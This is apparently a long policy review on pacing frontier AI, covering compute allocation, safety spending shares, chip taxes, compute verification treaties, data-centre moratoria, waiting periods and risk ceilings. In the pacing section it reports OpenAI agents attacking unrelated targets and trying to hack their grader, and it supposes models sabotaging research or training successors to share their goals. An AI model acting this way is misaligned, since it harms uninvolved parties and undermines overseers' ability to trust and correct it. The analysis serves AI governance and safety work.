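| Source of the extra safety compute | Hazard removed per unit of lost service, if the freed chips can serve customers | The same, if they can't |
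|---|---|---|
| Customers | 0.084 | 0.084 |
| Capability research | 0.062 | 0.111 |

Of the two sources, customers are better if they get more than 63.5 percent of the lab's compute after the final model is finished, and capability research is better if they get less.

When customers pay and most of the safety research is done early, the probability of catastrophe in Gan's model falls from 75 percent at full speed to 51 percent. If it starts at 25 percent, it falls to 14 percent. By Gan's equations, a constant safety share at the same cost would lower the probability from 75 to only about 58 percent, so doing the research early accounts for nearly a third of the 24-point drop. The best rule Gan tested that also slowed capability research lowered the probability by less than one more percentage point.

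If a lab spends more than about 64 percent of its compute on research, capability research becomes the cheaper source, even if customers could use every freed chip. Gan thinks this may be true of the lab that spends at least 73 percent of its compute budget on things other than serving paying customers, but some of that goes to safety research and ordinary internal use.

Gan's comparison also leaves out investors and rivals. A lab that takes compute from customers loses revenue now, and one that takes it from capability research may fall behind its rivals. Since investors would dislike both, a lab is unlikely to do either unless a rule also binds its competitors.

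### Minimum safety shares

Governments could require labs to spend a minimum share of their money or compute on safety. In 2024, Yoshua Bengio and other researchers called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. The current share is much lower. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* cites a figure from Anthropic that about 6 percent of research compute went to safety in one week of 2026.

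OpenAI made the best-known voluntary commitment in July 2023, when it pledged to devote 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then to aligning superintelligence over the next four years. In May 2024 it dissolved the team responsible. Jan Leike, who had co-led the team, wrote when he left that it had sometimes struggled to get compute. Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had never delivered the promised share.

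The pledge was also smaller than it sounded, because it covered only compute that OpenAI had already secured. If a company's compute doubles every six months, it has 256 times as much after four years, and 20 percent of the original amount is less than 0.1 percent of the new total. A useful rule would have to reserve a share of current compute for safety research, and inspectors would have to distinguish that research from capability research, which is difficult because some work counts as both.

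A safety rule would have limited effect while labs were racing, even if they obeyed it. Gan finds that making every lab spend 25 percent of its compute on safety lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 53.6 percent if labs move all their remaining compute into capability research. If they leave their spending on capability research unchanged, Gan's equations give about 46 percent. The rule therefore loses about a quarter of its benefit if labs respond by shifting compute from serving customers to capability research. A minimum safety share would work better alongside a limit on the speed of that research.

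### Chip taxes and compute prices

The economist Charles Jones has asked whether a tax on graphics processors, the main type of AI chip, should fund safety research. If a government added 25 percent to the price of all chips and a lab kept its chip budget the same, the lab could afford 20 percent fewer chips. In Gan's model, that would delay the final AI model by only 1.3 months, but the tax would collect a fifth of the lab's chip budget. A tax of this size would therefore matter mainly through how the government spent the revenue.

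Higher prices could even make AI less safe. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, let competing developers divide the compute they buy between performance and safety. Their result depends on how quickly each improves with compute, and on how much harder a more capable system is to make safe. With identical developers, dearer compute improves safety only if

difficulty > (returns to safety spending) ÷ (returns to performance spending)

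where "difficulty" is the percentage by which safety falls when performance rises by 1 percent.

If safety and performance both grow with the square root of compute, the right-hand side is 1. Developers who halve both kinds of spending then improve their odds of avoiding a disaster by about 41 percent if the difficulty is 2, but worsen them by about 16 percent if it is 0.5. Nobody knows the difficulty for frontier AI, so a government can't assume that a chip tax would help.

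Jensen and colleagues also consider subsidising compute for one developer. A large enough subsidy makes a disaster very unlikely, because the favoured developer no longer has to worry about rivals and can spend freely on safety. A small subsidy can increase the risk by intensifying the race. The large subsidy would also leave one company with enormous power, a harm the model leaves out.

### Liability and insurance

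Companies would have more reason to be careful if they had to pay for the harm they caused, and Gan's results suggest that this could help a lot. A regulator who first made each lab bear all the danger it created would remove around 60 percent of the extra risk from racing. This figure follows by subtraction from two others. The prize, which is one of the two forces behind racing, explains over 90 percent of the extra risk if a regulator removes it first, and 65 percent when averaged over both orders of removing the forces.

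Ordinary liability couldn't achieve that, because a company can't pay more than it owns and there may be no court to sue in after a loss of human control. Compulsory insurance solves part of the problem because the company pays before anything goes wrong. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that insurers would insist on minimum safety measures, since they aren't competing to develop AI and don't have to choose between research projects. But insurers need a way to estimate the risk, and there are no past losses from AI catastrophes to learn from.

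### Conditions from investors

Investors could refuse to fund a company that cut safety testing. Their influence is greatest when a company needs money. Mowshowitz calculates that Anthropic has spent very little of the $141 billion it has raised. But Anthropic will need more money to meet its compute commitments, so investors may have more influence later.

Who controls the company also affects safety. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a type of company that balances profit with a social purpose. Its president, Daniela Amodei, told Fortune (2026) that it might make choices that feel "in conflict with just the pure commercial interests of the business". Mowshowitz expects the founders to keep control after the company sells shares to the public, and notes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust meant to protect its mission. This arrangement protects the founders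 from investors who want more caution as well as those who want more speed.

### Agreements and sharing the prize

Six companies, including Google, OpenAI and Nvidia, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. It commits them to safety controls and audits but includes no penalties or limits on speed. Gan concludes that it won't slow the race, because each lab still gains as much from going faster, although the audits may reduce risk in other ways.

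Developers could also make winning less valuable. Under a windfall clause, a company promises to give away part of any extremely large profits. Gan finds that complete openness would have a stronger effect. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace of the common rule. In practice, labs publish late and keep some research secret, and anything they publish also reaches foreign rivals.

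### Do funders discourage research on pace?

Some critics claim that people with a financial interest in AI companies pay for much AI safety research, and that they avoid funding work on slowing AI down. Transformer reports that Holly Elmore, the executive director of PauseAI US, has publicly accused Coefficient Giving of not funding her organisation "because they serve Anthropic's interests". Coefficient is Transformer's main funder.

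Several ties between AI safety funding and Anthropic are documented. Coefficient, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, acknowledges that it provides a large share of philanthropic funding for AI safety. Most of its money comes from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor in Anthropic, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, now works at Anthropic and is married to Daniela Amodei.

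The financial interests are likely to grow. Anthropic's seven founders have promised to give away 80 percent of their wealth. Transformer valued those pledges at $37.8 billion when the company was worth $380 billion. At the $965 billion valuation that Fortune reported in June, the pledges would be worth about $96 billion if the founders' shares of the company were unchanged. A charity that expected some of that money would receive less if a pause in AI development reduced Anthropic's value.

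None of this shows that Coefficient rejects research on pace because of anyone's shares. It may think such projects are less useful, or that particular applicants are weak. Its donors also have preferences unrelated to Anthropic. For example, the forum user lukeprog, writing as a member of Coefficient's staff, said Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation didn't consider itself the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre AI policy advocacy.

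Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, denies that it works for Anthropic. "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation," he said in an interview with Smith (2026), *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. He also said he didn't think Coefficient had the same personal stakes as others in the rivalry between Anthropic and OpenAI. Transformer describes a post in which Coefficient asked other funders to correct its blind spots.

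People with ties to AI companies sometimes write in favour of restraint. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, supports "significant effort going towards capability restraint". But he opposes shifting the field almost entirely from technical research to restraint, and Karnofsky has argued for helping companies reduce risk in ways that don't slow them down. A critic could say that industry funders tolerate research on pace as long as nobody tries to enforce a slowdown.

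Some organisations avoid the problem by refusing the money. METR, which tests frontier models, doesn't accept donations from AI companies or their executives. To find out whether the problem is real, someone would have to compare the proposals about pace that Coefficient rejected with equally strong proposals it funded on other subjects.

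## Can chips, data centres and power be used to make AI safer?

Most investment in AI goes into physical equipment, which governments can find, count and sometimes switch off. That makes chips and data centres useful for enforcing limits on AI, at least for the largest models. But most current bans on data centres have aims other than safety, and they have delayed very little construction.

### Why compute is easier to control than ideas

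*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) gives four reasons why governments can control compute more easily than data, algorithms or trained models:

- They can detect it, because training a large model often takes thousands of specialised chips in a data centre that uses a lot of power.
- They can keep people from getting it. A customs officer can stop a chip at a border, but anyone can copy an algorithm.
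- They can measure it, by counting chips and multiplying by what each can do.
- A small number of companies dominate key steps of production, such as designing the chips and making the machines that print their circuits.

A rule can then set a compute threshold, which *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) defines as the amount of compute above which a violation becomes possible. Inspectors check everything above the threshold and can ignore the rest. Compute is usually measured in FLOPs, which are single steps of arithmetic such as a multiplication. The paper covers only specialised AI chips, not consumer graphics cards, which is reasonable as long as those cards are too weak to matter.

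### What cloud companies can see

Many AI developers rent chips from cloud companies, which keep records for billing. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, argue that these companies could help regulate AI in the way banks help prevent money laundering, by checking who their customers are, keeping records and cutting off anyone who breaks the rules.

A cloud company can probably use information it mostly already has to tell whether a customer is training a large model or using a finished one, and how much compute the job takes. It would need access to the customer's code and data to tell what data the model learns from or whether the developer ran a particular safety test.

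This works less well for the biggest developers. Google trains models in its own data centres, so it would be reporting on itself. Heim and colleagues would apply the rules to internal use too, but somebody would still have to check the records. They also warn that developers may move to countries with weaker oversight. The American rules they used as a case study no longer apply, because Donald Trump revoked the executive order behind them in January 2025.

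It is even harder to tell what research is for. Suppose a company is allowed to use 10,000 chips to make its models more honest. To the cloud provider, that training run would look much the same as one that teaches a model to write better software. Even reading the code might not reveal the purpose, because a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product. Records of compute can therefore help enforce a limit on total training, but not a limit that exempts safety research.

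### What chips could prove

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers how to verify where chips are, that known chips aren't doing a large training run, and that the results of model evaluations are authentic.

To check a chip's location, a server in a known place could send it a message that only that chip can answer. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within two milliseconds would put the chip within 300 kilometres. To let inspectors check what a chip has been doing, the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023 that chips keep a log by occasionally saving a fingerprint of the model they are training. The developer would later show inspectors how it trained the model, and they would repeat a short stretch of the training to see whether the fingerprints matched. A chip could also sign a record tying a test result to the exact model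 tested, so that a company couldn't test a harmless model and release a different one.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, consider remote checks like these immature. An owner could refuse to install the software that makes a chip report on itself, and nobody could do much about it without knowing where the chip was. Scher and colleagues would start with inspectors who have continuous physical access, and later move to tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips.

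### A treaty based on chips

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted their agreement to stop anyone from building superintelligence until it is safe, which might take decades. The United States and China would lead it. The researchers estimate that if the United States paused without China, a Chinese company would catch up in only about six months.

| Size of training run | Rule |
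|---|---|
| More than 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Less than 10²² FLOP | Needs neither |

People could keep using existing models under the agreement, but the limit on training new ones is low. Training DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, both released in 2025, took about four and five times as much compute, respectively, as the agreement would allow. Scher and colleagues set the limit cautiously because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous.

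A low limit also makes cheating harder to detect. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, might do 400 trillion operations a second in practice. At that rate, about 320 of them could finish a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in three months. They would fit in one room and use roughly half a megawatt, a tiny fraction of what a frontier data centre uses. The agreement therefore bans any group of more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, outside monitored facilities. Sixteen would take about five years to complete the same run.

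Governments would have to find the chips that companies have already bought, using sales records, power consumption, whistleblowers, spies and surprise inspections. Scher and colleagues reject the easier option of monitoring only new chips because the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total.

A limit on compute also becomes less effective as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, in a little over four years, a training run of 10²² FLOP would produce a model as good as one trained with 10²⁴ FLOP today. Sixteen unmonitored H100s could finish the smaller run in less than three weeks.

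For this reason the agreement would also ban some research on algorithms. Scher and colleagues accept that banning research is normally a bad idea, but they think this ban is feasible because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the work. Inspectors would interview researchers and protect whistleblowers, and developers of medium-sized models could use only approved training methods. This is the hardest part to verify, since a researcher can work on an algorithm with a whiteboard.

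Timing is another problem. Scher and colleagues wrote in November 2025 that governments needed to stop AI development before anyone had trained a model that was dangerous to use, or that could substantially automate AI development. After that, controlling training wouldn't be enough, and inspectors would also have to control how people use models. Anthropic's model already writes most of the company's code. Coding is only part of AI research, but a treaty signed now would probably need the more intrusive controls on use.

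They also concede that a government could abuse the power to monitor chips and researchers. But they think a race to superintelligence carries a greater risk of tyranny, because it could leave a handful of people in control of the most powerful technology ever built. Someone who doubts that superintelligence is close would weigh the two dangers differently.

### Why growing compute makes a pause harder to keep

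The stock of chips that builds up during a pause also helps anyone who cheats before the pause ends, and Gan (2026) calculates by how much in *Agreements Have a Clock*.

In Gan's model, two countries stop capability research but continue safety research. The follower is six months behind the leader. If it secretly restarted capability research on the first day of the pause, it would take 12 months to catch up, because it makes most of its early progress by learning from the leader and has less to learn as it gets closer. The leader would therefore have 12 months to notice and respond.

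Compute doubles every six months during the pause. A follower that waits two years before cheating has 16 times as many chips as it had at the start, and catches up in 5.7 months. Neither country's models improve during those two years, so an observer who looked only at the models would see no change.

Whether a country cheats depends on its chance of getting caught in time. Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 if both comply, 3.2 if it cheats and gets away with it, and 1.0 if its rival finds out in time and restarts the race. If *q* is the chance of getting caught in time, a country complies when

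2.5 ≥ 1.0 × *q* + 3.2 × (1 − *q*)

This requires *q* to be at least 32 percent. The less time there is to catch a cheat, the more intensive and expensive the monitoring has to be. Each country gains 1.5 from cooperating rather than racing, so neither will spend more than that on monitoring. At the cost Gan assumes, 1.5 buys monitoring that would take 18 months on average to discover a cheat (a rate of 0.056 a month).

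| Months into the pause | Months a cheat needs to catch up | Discoveries per month needed to deter cheating | Affordable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | No |

The agreement stops being worth its cost after 18.9 months. If monitoring cost half as much, it would last 31.8 months, and if it cost twice as much, the countries would never sign. If compute doubled every three months, the agreement would last 10.9 months. Two countries with equal compute couldn't make an agreement work at the original monitoring cost, even if one was six months behind. The AI Futures Project has proposed a pause from 2035 to 2040, much longer than any of these agreements.

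The dates are only illustrations, because Gan chose the payoffs and says no evidence guides the values behind them. The model also assumes that overtaking the leader for a while is enough to win, but in Gan's simulation, a leader that waited out a 36-month pause would temporarily lose the lead and still reach the final milestone first. An agreement that barely deters cheating would also be fragile, because a country that cheated would have a 68 percent chance of getting away with it.

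The direction of the effect is more convincing than the dates, because it depends only on compute growing and a cheat being able to use it. In Gan's equations, the time available to respond wouldn't shrink if both countries also stopped adding chips. That would be expensive, because the same chips serve customers. Scher and colleagues considered going further by dismantling existing chips and factories, so that a country that broke the agreement might need a decade to rebuild. They left the chips in place to make the agreement more politically acceptable.

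Gan suggests that the countries also commit to the same amount of safety research. In the model, this makes cooperation safer and so more valuable, and the agreement lasts 25.5 months instead of 18.9. But inspectors would have to confirm that the other side was really doing safety research, and they couldn't do that from records of compute.

### Choices that data centres lock in

A government that wants to inspect or shut down data centres in 2030 will have to deal with the ones companies are building now. One large campus is easier to inspect than fifty small sites. A government can inspect data centres in another country only if that country agrees. Scher and colleagues expect tracking to get harder the longer governments wait, as chips spread and states begin to see a reason to build secret facilities.

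*Data Center Discontent Drives State Legislation Surge* (Bernard, 2026) describes bills that would make data centres supply some of their own power, so that households don't pay for new power stations. This is a sensible way to protect consumers, but it could make oversight harder, because a data centre with its own gas turbines shows up less clearly in a utility's records and the grid operator can't switch it off.

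A data centre that only trains models is also easier to switch off than one that runs hospital software as well. Companies like to mix training with other work because they can move chips to whichever use pays better. A regulator might reasonably ask for some separation before construction starts, when separating them is presumably much cheaper.

### Would banning new data centres slow AI?

Opposition to data centres grew quickly in the United States in 2026. Bernard, who tracks legislation for an environmental justice group, counted about 470 bills on data centres in the 2026 legislative sessions, of which 47 had passed by the end of July. The bills cover issues such as electricity costs, secret agreements between developers and officials, and who pays to clear an abandoned site. Some local activists oppose data centres because they oppose AI, but Bernard found almost no sign of this motive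 in state bills.

The main exception is in Congress, where Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez want a national halt to AI data centre construction, partly to give democracy "a chance to catch up" (Sanders's Senate office, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026). Their Senate bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, cites warnings about human extinction as well as job losses. It would stop companies from building or upgrading AI data centres until Congress had passed laws requiring federal approval of AI products before release, protecting workers, and preventing higher electricity bills and environmental damage. Siegel and Portuondo (2026) reported in *Data center moratorium still has few takers on Capitol Hill* that few members of Congress supported a moratorium in July.

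States have gone further in practice. In April, Maine's governor vetoed a moratorium that the legislature had passed. In July, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the first statewide one. According to the law firm Linklaters, it pauses environmental permits for a year for data centres that can use 50 megawatts or more, while officials write rules to protect the environment and the grid. New York had almost no large data centres at the time (Izaguirre (2026), in *New York, a state without nearly any data centers, becomes first*), but developers had asked to connect nearly 12 gigawatts of them. By December, a stricter bill was on its way to Hochul (Dalban (2026), in *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far Enough*).

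Texas matters more to the industry, but its pause was brief. Governor Greg Abbott stopped approvals of environmental permits for data centres in September, during his re-election campaign (Cobler, 2026, *Texas pauses environmental permit approval for data centers*). Two advocacy groups identified 35 permitting actions that regulators took in the following weeks (Baddour, 2026, *Texas Continued Permitting Data Centers After Abbott’s Pause, Report Finds*). Abbott lost the election, and officials were processing permits again by mid-November (Foxhall, 2026, *Texas officials resume environmental permits for data centers*).

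Local bans have had little effect on total data-centre capacity. The research firm SemiAnalysis checked projects in areas covered by more than 300 local moratoria, excluding the Texas pause. It found that the bans will probably delay only 2.3 of the about 21 gigawatts planned in those areas (Tom's Hardware, *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*). By comparison, companies expect to bring 38 gigawatts online in 2027. Many bans don't cover a project's site, or they come too late to affect its permit.

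Even if all 2.3 gigawatts had been due in 2027, they would have been only 6 percent of that year's new capacity. A lab whose compute doubles every six months would make up a 6 percent loss in about two weeks.

Shortages seem to have slowed construction more than bans have. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reported that more than a quarter of the 110 data-centre projects due in 2025 were late. Korolov (2026) reported in *Data center energy constraints and moratoriums are mounting* that power and other constraints were delaying even more projects than moratoria were.

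A local ban mostly moves or postpones a project. Developers can train a model far from the people who will use it, so a company that can't build in one county can look for land in the next. Bans adopted to protect the grid are also an unreliable way to slow AI, because a company can overcome the objection by paying for its own power station. Residents may still get what they wanted, which was usually cheaper electricity or less disruption.

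A national halt could do much more. In Gan's model of a leading lab, the last stage of development takes over a year longer if compute stops growing. The lab could offset some of that by moving chips from customers to research. It might also build abroad, so the Sanders bill would ban exports of AI hardware to countries without similar laws. That could keep American companies from moving their data centres to the Persian Gulf, for example, but it couldn't stop China from using chips it makes itself.

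### Does AI safety depend on a stable world?

Some critics say AI safety researchers ignore the physical world and take reliable electricity, intact supply chains and working institutions for granted. Mines are yielding poorer ore, so each tonne of metal takes more energy to produce. Fossil fuels still supply about 80 percent of the world's primary energy, and forests and oceans may be losing some of their ability to absorb the resulting carbon dioxide. AI adds to demand for the same metals that wind turbines and batteries need. The critics argue that if shortages destabilise societies, safety measures designed for a stable world may fail.

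The figures on AI's energy use are mostly sound, but they can be misleading. The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimated in April 2025 that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, or 1.5 percent of the world's total. It expected them to use about 945 terawatt-hours by 2030, just under 3 percent. Their use would grow by 15 percent a year, more than four times as fast as in all other sectors combined. But because their share is small to begin with, data centres account for less than a tenth of the growth in global electricity demand over that period. In the United States they account for nearly half, which helps explain why the protests are there.

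The IEA expected coal and gas to supply more than 40 percent of the extra power for data centres until 2030, and renewables to supply nearly half. AI's emissions are therefore a harm, and work to reduce them counts as AI safety under the Safety Conception.

The evidence on minerals is weaker. In 2021 Simon Michaux of the Geological Survey of Finland calculated how much metal the world would need to replace fossil fuels. The think tank Carbon Tracker objected that he had overestimated the need for batteries by assuming types that manufacturers were already abandoning. Both sides accept that there are bottlenecks, but neither included AI's demand. Figures on mining's energy use can also mislead if they leave out growth in output. Energy use in Chile's copper mines rose 46 percent between 2003 and 2013, but output rose 30 percent, so the energy used per tonne of copper rose only about 12 percent.

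Land absorbed unusually little carbon dioxide in 2023, which may be a sign of lasting damage. But that year also saw the start of an El Niño, a periodic warming of the Pacific that tends to bring drought to tropical forests, and a single year can't establish a trend.

Safety measures may still work even if all these trends continue. A test showing that a model refuses to help make a biological weapon is no less accurate when copper prices rise. Measures that rely on people and equipment are more vulnerable. In a power shortage, a company might switch off the systems that monitor its AI agents before it turned away paying customers. A government facing food riots might stop paying for inspectors. These failures are plausible but speculative, and how likely they are depends on how much safety relies on monitoring and inspection rather than on the model itself.

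Scarcity could also reduce some of the danger, since expensive power and chips would slow the development of stronger models. Bengio and colleagues judged that energy would probably not stop the growth of training compute before 2030. That could be because there is enough energy for everyone, or because AI companies can outbid other users. In the second case, the shortage would affect factories and households first, while frontier development continued at nearly the same pace in a less stable society. The critics' argument is most worrying in this case, and it depends more on prices and political choices than on whether the world runs out of copper.

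## How could the pace of AI be measured and limited?

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that AI companies must improve their models more slowly, so that work on preventing harm has time to keep up. Amodei still thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when the Future of Life Institute asked for one. Models then couldn't act coherently as agents or deceive people to any significant degree, so researchers would have had little to study. Current models do show the problems that worry him, and he believes that spending an extra year or two on alignment could greatly reduce the risk.

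Two developments changed Amodei's mind. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because models were helping to build their successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. The second was the break-in at Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program grading them. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the whole internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

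Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, governments would seek an agreement that included authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step alone. Amodei says some forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult without government support, presumably because competition law restricts what rivals may agree on.

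Others in the industry had asked for this before him. In July, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing. The leaders of OpenAI and other companies also made commitments in September, according to the Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026). In November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he hoped the field could agree on common limits.

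Amodei (2026) proposed legislation in a second essay that month, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier. He wants any federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed in most areas, and companies to remain liable for harm caused by their carelessness even if they comply with that law.

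Anthropic also took voluntary measures. It will try waiting 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable. It also delayed the start of its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. According to Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (2026), the start moved from November to January. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company mainly wanted time to protect its models from theft and improve its alignment work, and that no security incident prompted the delay.

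Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that no one knows what pacing would mean in practice, so opponents attack things nobody has proposed and supporters promise benefits that might not follow. Leicht expects governments to try pacing anyway, and to choose a flawed version if nobody has worked out a better one. The main options for pacing limit quite different things.

| Instrument | What it limits | What an inspector has to find out |
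|---|---|---|
| Cap on research compute | Compute spent on making models more capable | What each job on the company's chips is for |
| Minimum compute shares | The compute left over after serving customers and doing safety research | The same, and whether the company publishes its safety research |
| Waiting period | Use of a new model to help build the next one | Which model did which piece of research |
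| Safety case | Training or use of a particular model | Whether the argument that the model is safe holds up |
| Monthly risk ceiling | The chance of catastrophe that a company may create each month | That chance |
| Perplexity limit | How well a model predicts text after pretraining | The model's score on a test that developers can't manipulate |

### Limits on compute for AI research

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that companies disclose how they use their compute and then move much of it away from capability research. A company would log every job on its chips, classify the jobs using AI and human reviewers, and publish the totals for an independent auditor to verify. In their example, capability research falls from 64 percent of a company's compute to 19 percent, while the share for serving customers rises from 19 percent to 51 percent.

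Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that capping research at 15 percent of compute from January 2027 would delay the "intelligence explosion", a period of very rapid AI-driven progress, by a year. A simple calculation gives a similar figure. A company that cuts research from 64 to 15 percent of its compute keeps less than a quarter of its research compute. If its total compute doubles every six months, its research compute returns to its earlier level in just over a year.

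A cap on the share of compute therefore postpones growth in research compute without stopping it. A cap on the amount would be much stricter. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, suggests limiting spending on AI research to zero, or to 10 percent of what a company spent on all compute at the end of 2026. If the company's compute quadrupled over the following year at constant prices, the 10 percent limit would equal only 2.5 percent of its new total compute spending.

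The most obvious way to evade a limit on capability research is to call the research something else. Larsen and Dean would therefore count any work that makes models more capable, even if it also makes them safer. That closes one loophole but could discourage valuable safety research that also increases capability. They admit that they have no crisp definition and that many cases are borderline. Safety researchers could help by measuring how much different kinds of alignment work add to capability.

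A company could also get more out of the compute it was still allowed to use. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* points out that some training methods produce more capability than others from the same amount of compute. A company under a cap would favour the most efficient methods, so auditors would have to keep measuring capability as well as counting chips.

*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) suggests minimum shares instead, for example 70 percent of compute for serving customers and 25 percent for safety research, which would leave at most 5 percent for capability research. Auditors wouldn't need to decide what counts as safety research, because the company would have to publish nearly all the code and results produced with that 25 percent. A company that secretly used this compute to improve its models would be giving the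 improvements to its competitors.

This cleverly avoids the problem of classification, but publication can't show that the research is good. A company could meet the requirement with huge experiments from which nobody learns anything. It could also sell cheap computing to a friendly start-up that did AI research for it, and count that as serving customers. Larsen and Dean partly deal with a related trick by having companies report separately how much of their work serving customers produces data for training new models.

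Lifland and colleagues would adjust the minimum compute shares as evaluators measured what frontier models could do. Without such adjustments, as *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* explains, rules about compute shares fix when new capabilities arrive and let the danger vary with the productivity of safety research. A risk ceiling instead fixes the danger and lets the dates vary.

### Waiting periods

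Under a waiting period, a company can't use a much more capable model to improve future models until some time after training it. Amodei suggests an initial period of 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could extend.

The resulting delay can be shorter than the wait. Suppose a lab needs 12 units of research to build its next model, and it does one unit a month with its old model and two with its new one. If it can use the new model at once, it needs six months. If it has to wait two months, it does two units in that time and the other ten in the next five months, for a total of seven months, so the two-month wait delays the next model by only one month. If the new model made research only 10 percent faster, the same wait would delay it by less than a week.

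A waiting period postpones later milestones by more than earlier ones, because the delays add up over successive models. It has the largest effect when new models greatly speed up research, which is when people would most want to slow AI down.

The AI Futures Project has modelled the delays from such measures. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives results for AI that fully automates AI research and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work. A wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone the first by about two months and the second by about 3.5 to 5 months. A 14-day wait would postpone the first by about two weeks and the second by about four.

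These figures are medians of wide distributions, and Lifland stresses their uncertainty. The estimate for the longer wait assumes that it begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, which Lifland calls generous. But Amodei's proposal would cover only models with significantly greater capabilities. The estimate for the 14-day wait assumes that the company keeps it in place throughout the period of rapid progress, but Anthropic has adopted it only as an experiment.

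In the same model, delaying pretraining by six weeks, as Anthropic has done, postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days. The effect is small because the company keeps doing research during the delay, so it can start the training run in January with better methods. Lifland thinks the estimate is slightly too low. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Both the estimate and Amodei could be right, because a delay can make one company lose its place in the race and hardly change when dangerous AI arrives. The estimate also doesn't measure any gains in security and alignment, which Anthropic wanted from the delay.

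Other proposals are stricter. Lifland and colleagues suggest that companies use only models that finished training perhaps nine months earlier, and Westover suggests six months. Besides slowing research, a long lag postpones the point at which a model could sabotage the company's research or train its successor to share its goals.

To enforce a waiting period, inspectors need records of which model did what. A company might avoid the rule by dividing one large improvement into smaller ones, each too small to trigger the waiting period. Or it could have the new model write training material for an older one, which would then do the research. Inspectors would also need a test of whether a model is capable enough for the rule to apply, and a way to measure how much AI is speeding up research. The 2026 Singapore Consensus lists the latter among the metrics that safety researchers still have to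 develop.

### Safety cases and risk ceilings

A safety case is an argument, backed by evidence, that a model won't cause serious harm or escape human control. In the version that Westover criticises, outside auditors judge the argument before the company deploys the model. If they find it unconvincing, the company must stop development until it has addressed their concerns.

Westover compares this to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge. Even a driver who knows exactly where the edge is should brake earlier, in case the brakes are weaker than expected. Spies could also steal a dangerous model that is nearly finished, even if the company never deploys it. And slowing down now gives rivals more reason for trust than promising to stop later.

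Westover's other main objection is that nobody knows, even in theory, how to show convincingly that a model capable of serious damage is safe. Auditors would have to rely on disputed judgments while companies pressed them for approval, and they might approve dangerous models. Companies would also have a reason to avoid tests in which a model might behave badly, so evaluators could learn less about the most advanced models than they do now.

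These are good arguments against relying on safety cases alone, but weaker ones against having them at all. A compute cap slows down a harmless model as much as a dangerous one, and a regulator can't use it to decide when to stop altogether. Amodei's version would let the government block training and use inside the company, as well as release. Lifland supports giving the government that power. He expects bitter disputes over how officials use it but thinks this is better than trusting companies to weigh the risks of their own work.

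Under a monthly risk ceiling, auditors would express their judgment of a company's risk as a number. Lifland and colleagues give the example of a limit of 1 percent existential risk per company per month, and they consider a well-run system of this kind the ideal. A company could choose the least burdensome way to stay under the limit. For instance, it might switch to a safer algorithm that was ten times less efficient, which would put it behind its rivals if there were no limit. It could also keep advancing when it had strong evidence that doing so was safe.

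Nobody can observe a 1 percent monthly risk of catastrophe. A company running a 5 percent monthly risk would still have a 54 percent chance of getting through a year without a catastrophe, so a good record would prove very little. Small risks also add up, and three companies at the 1 percent monthly limit would together have about a 30 percent chance of causing a catastrophe within a year.

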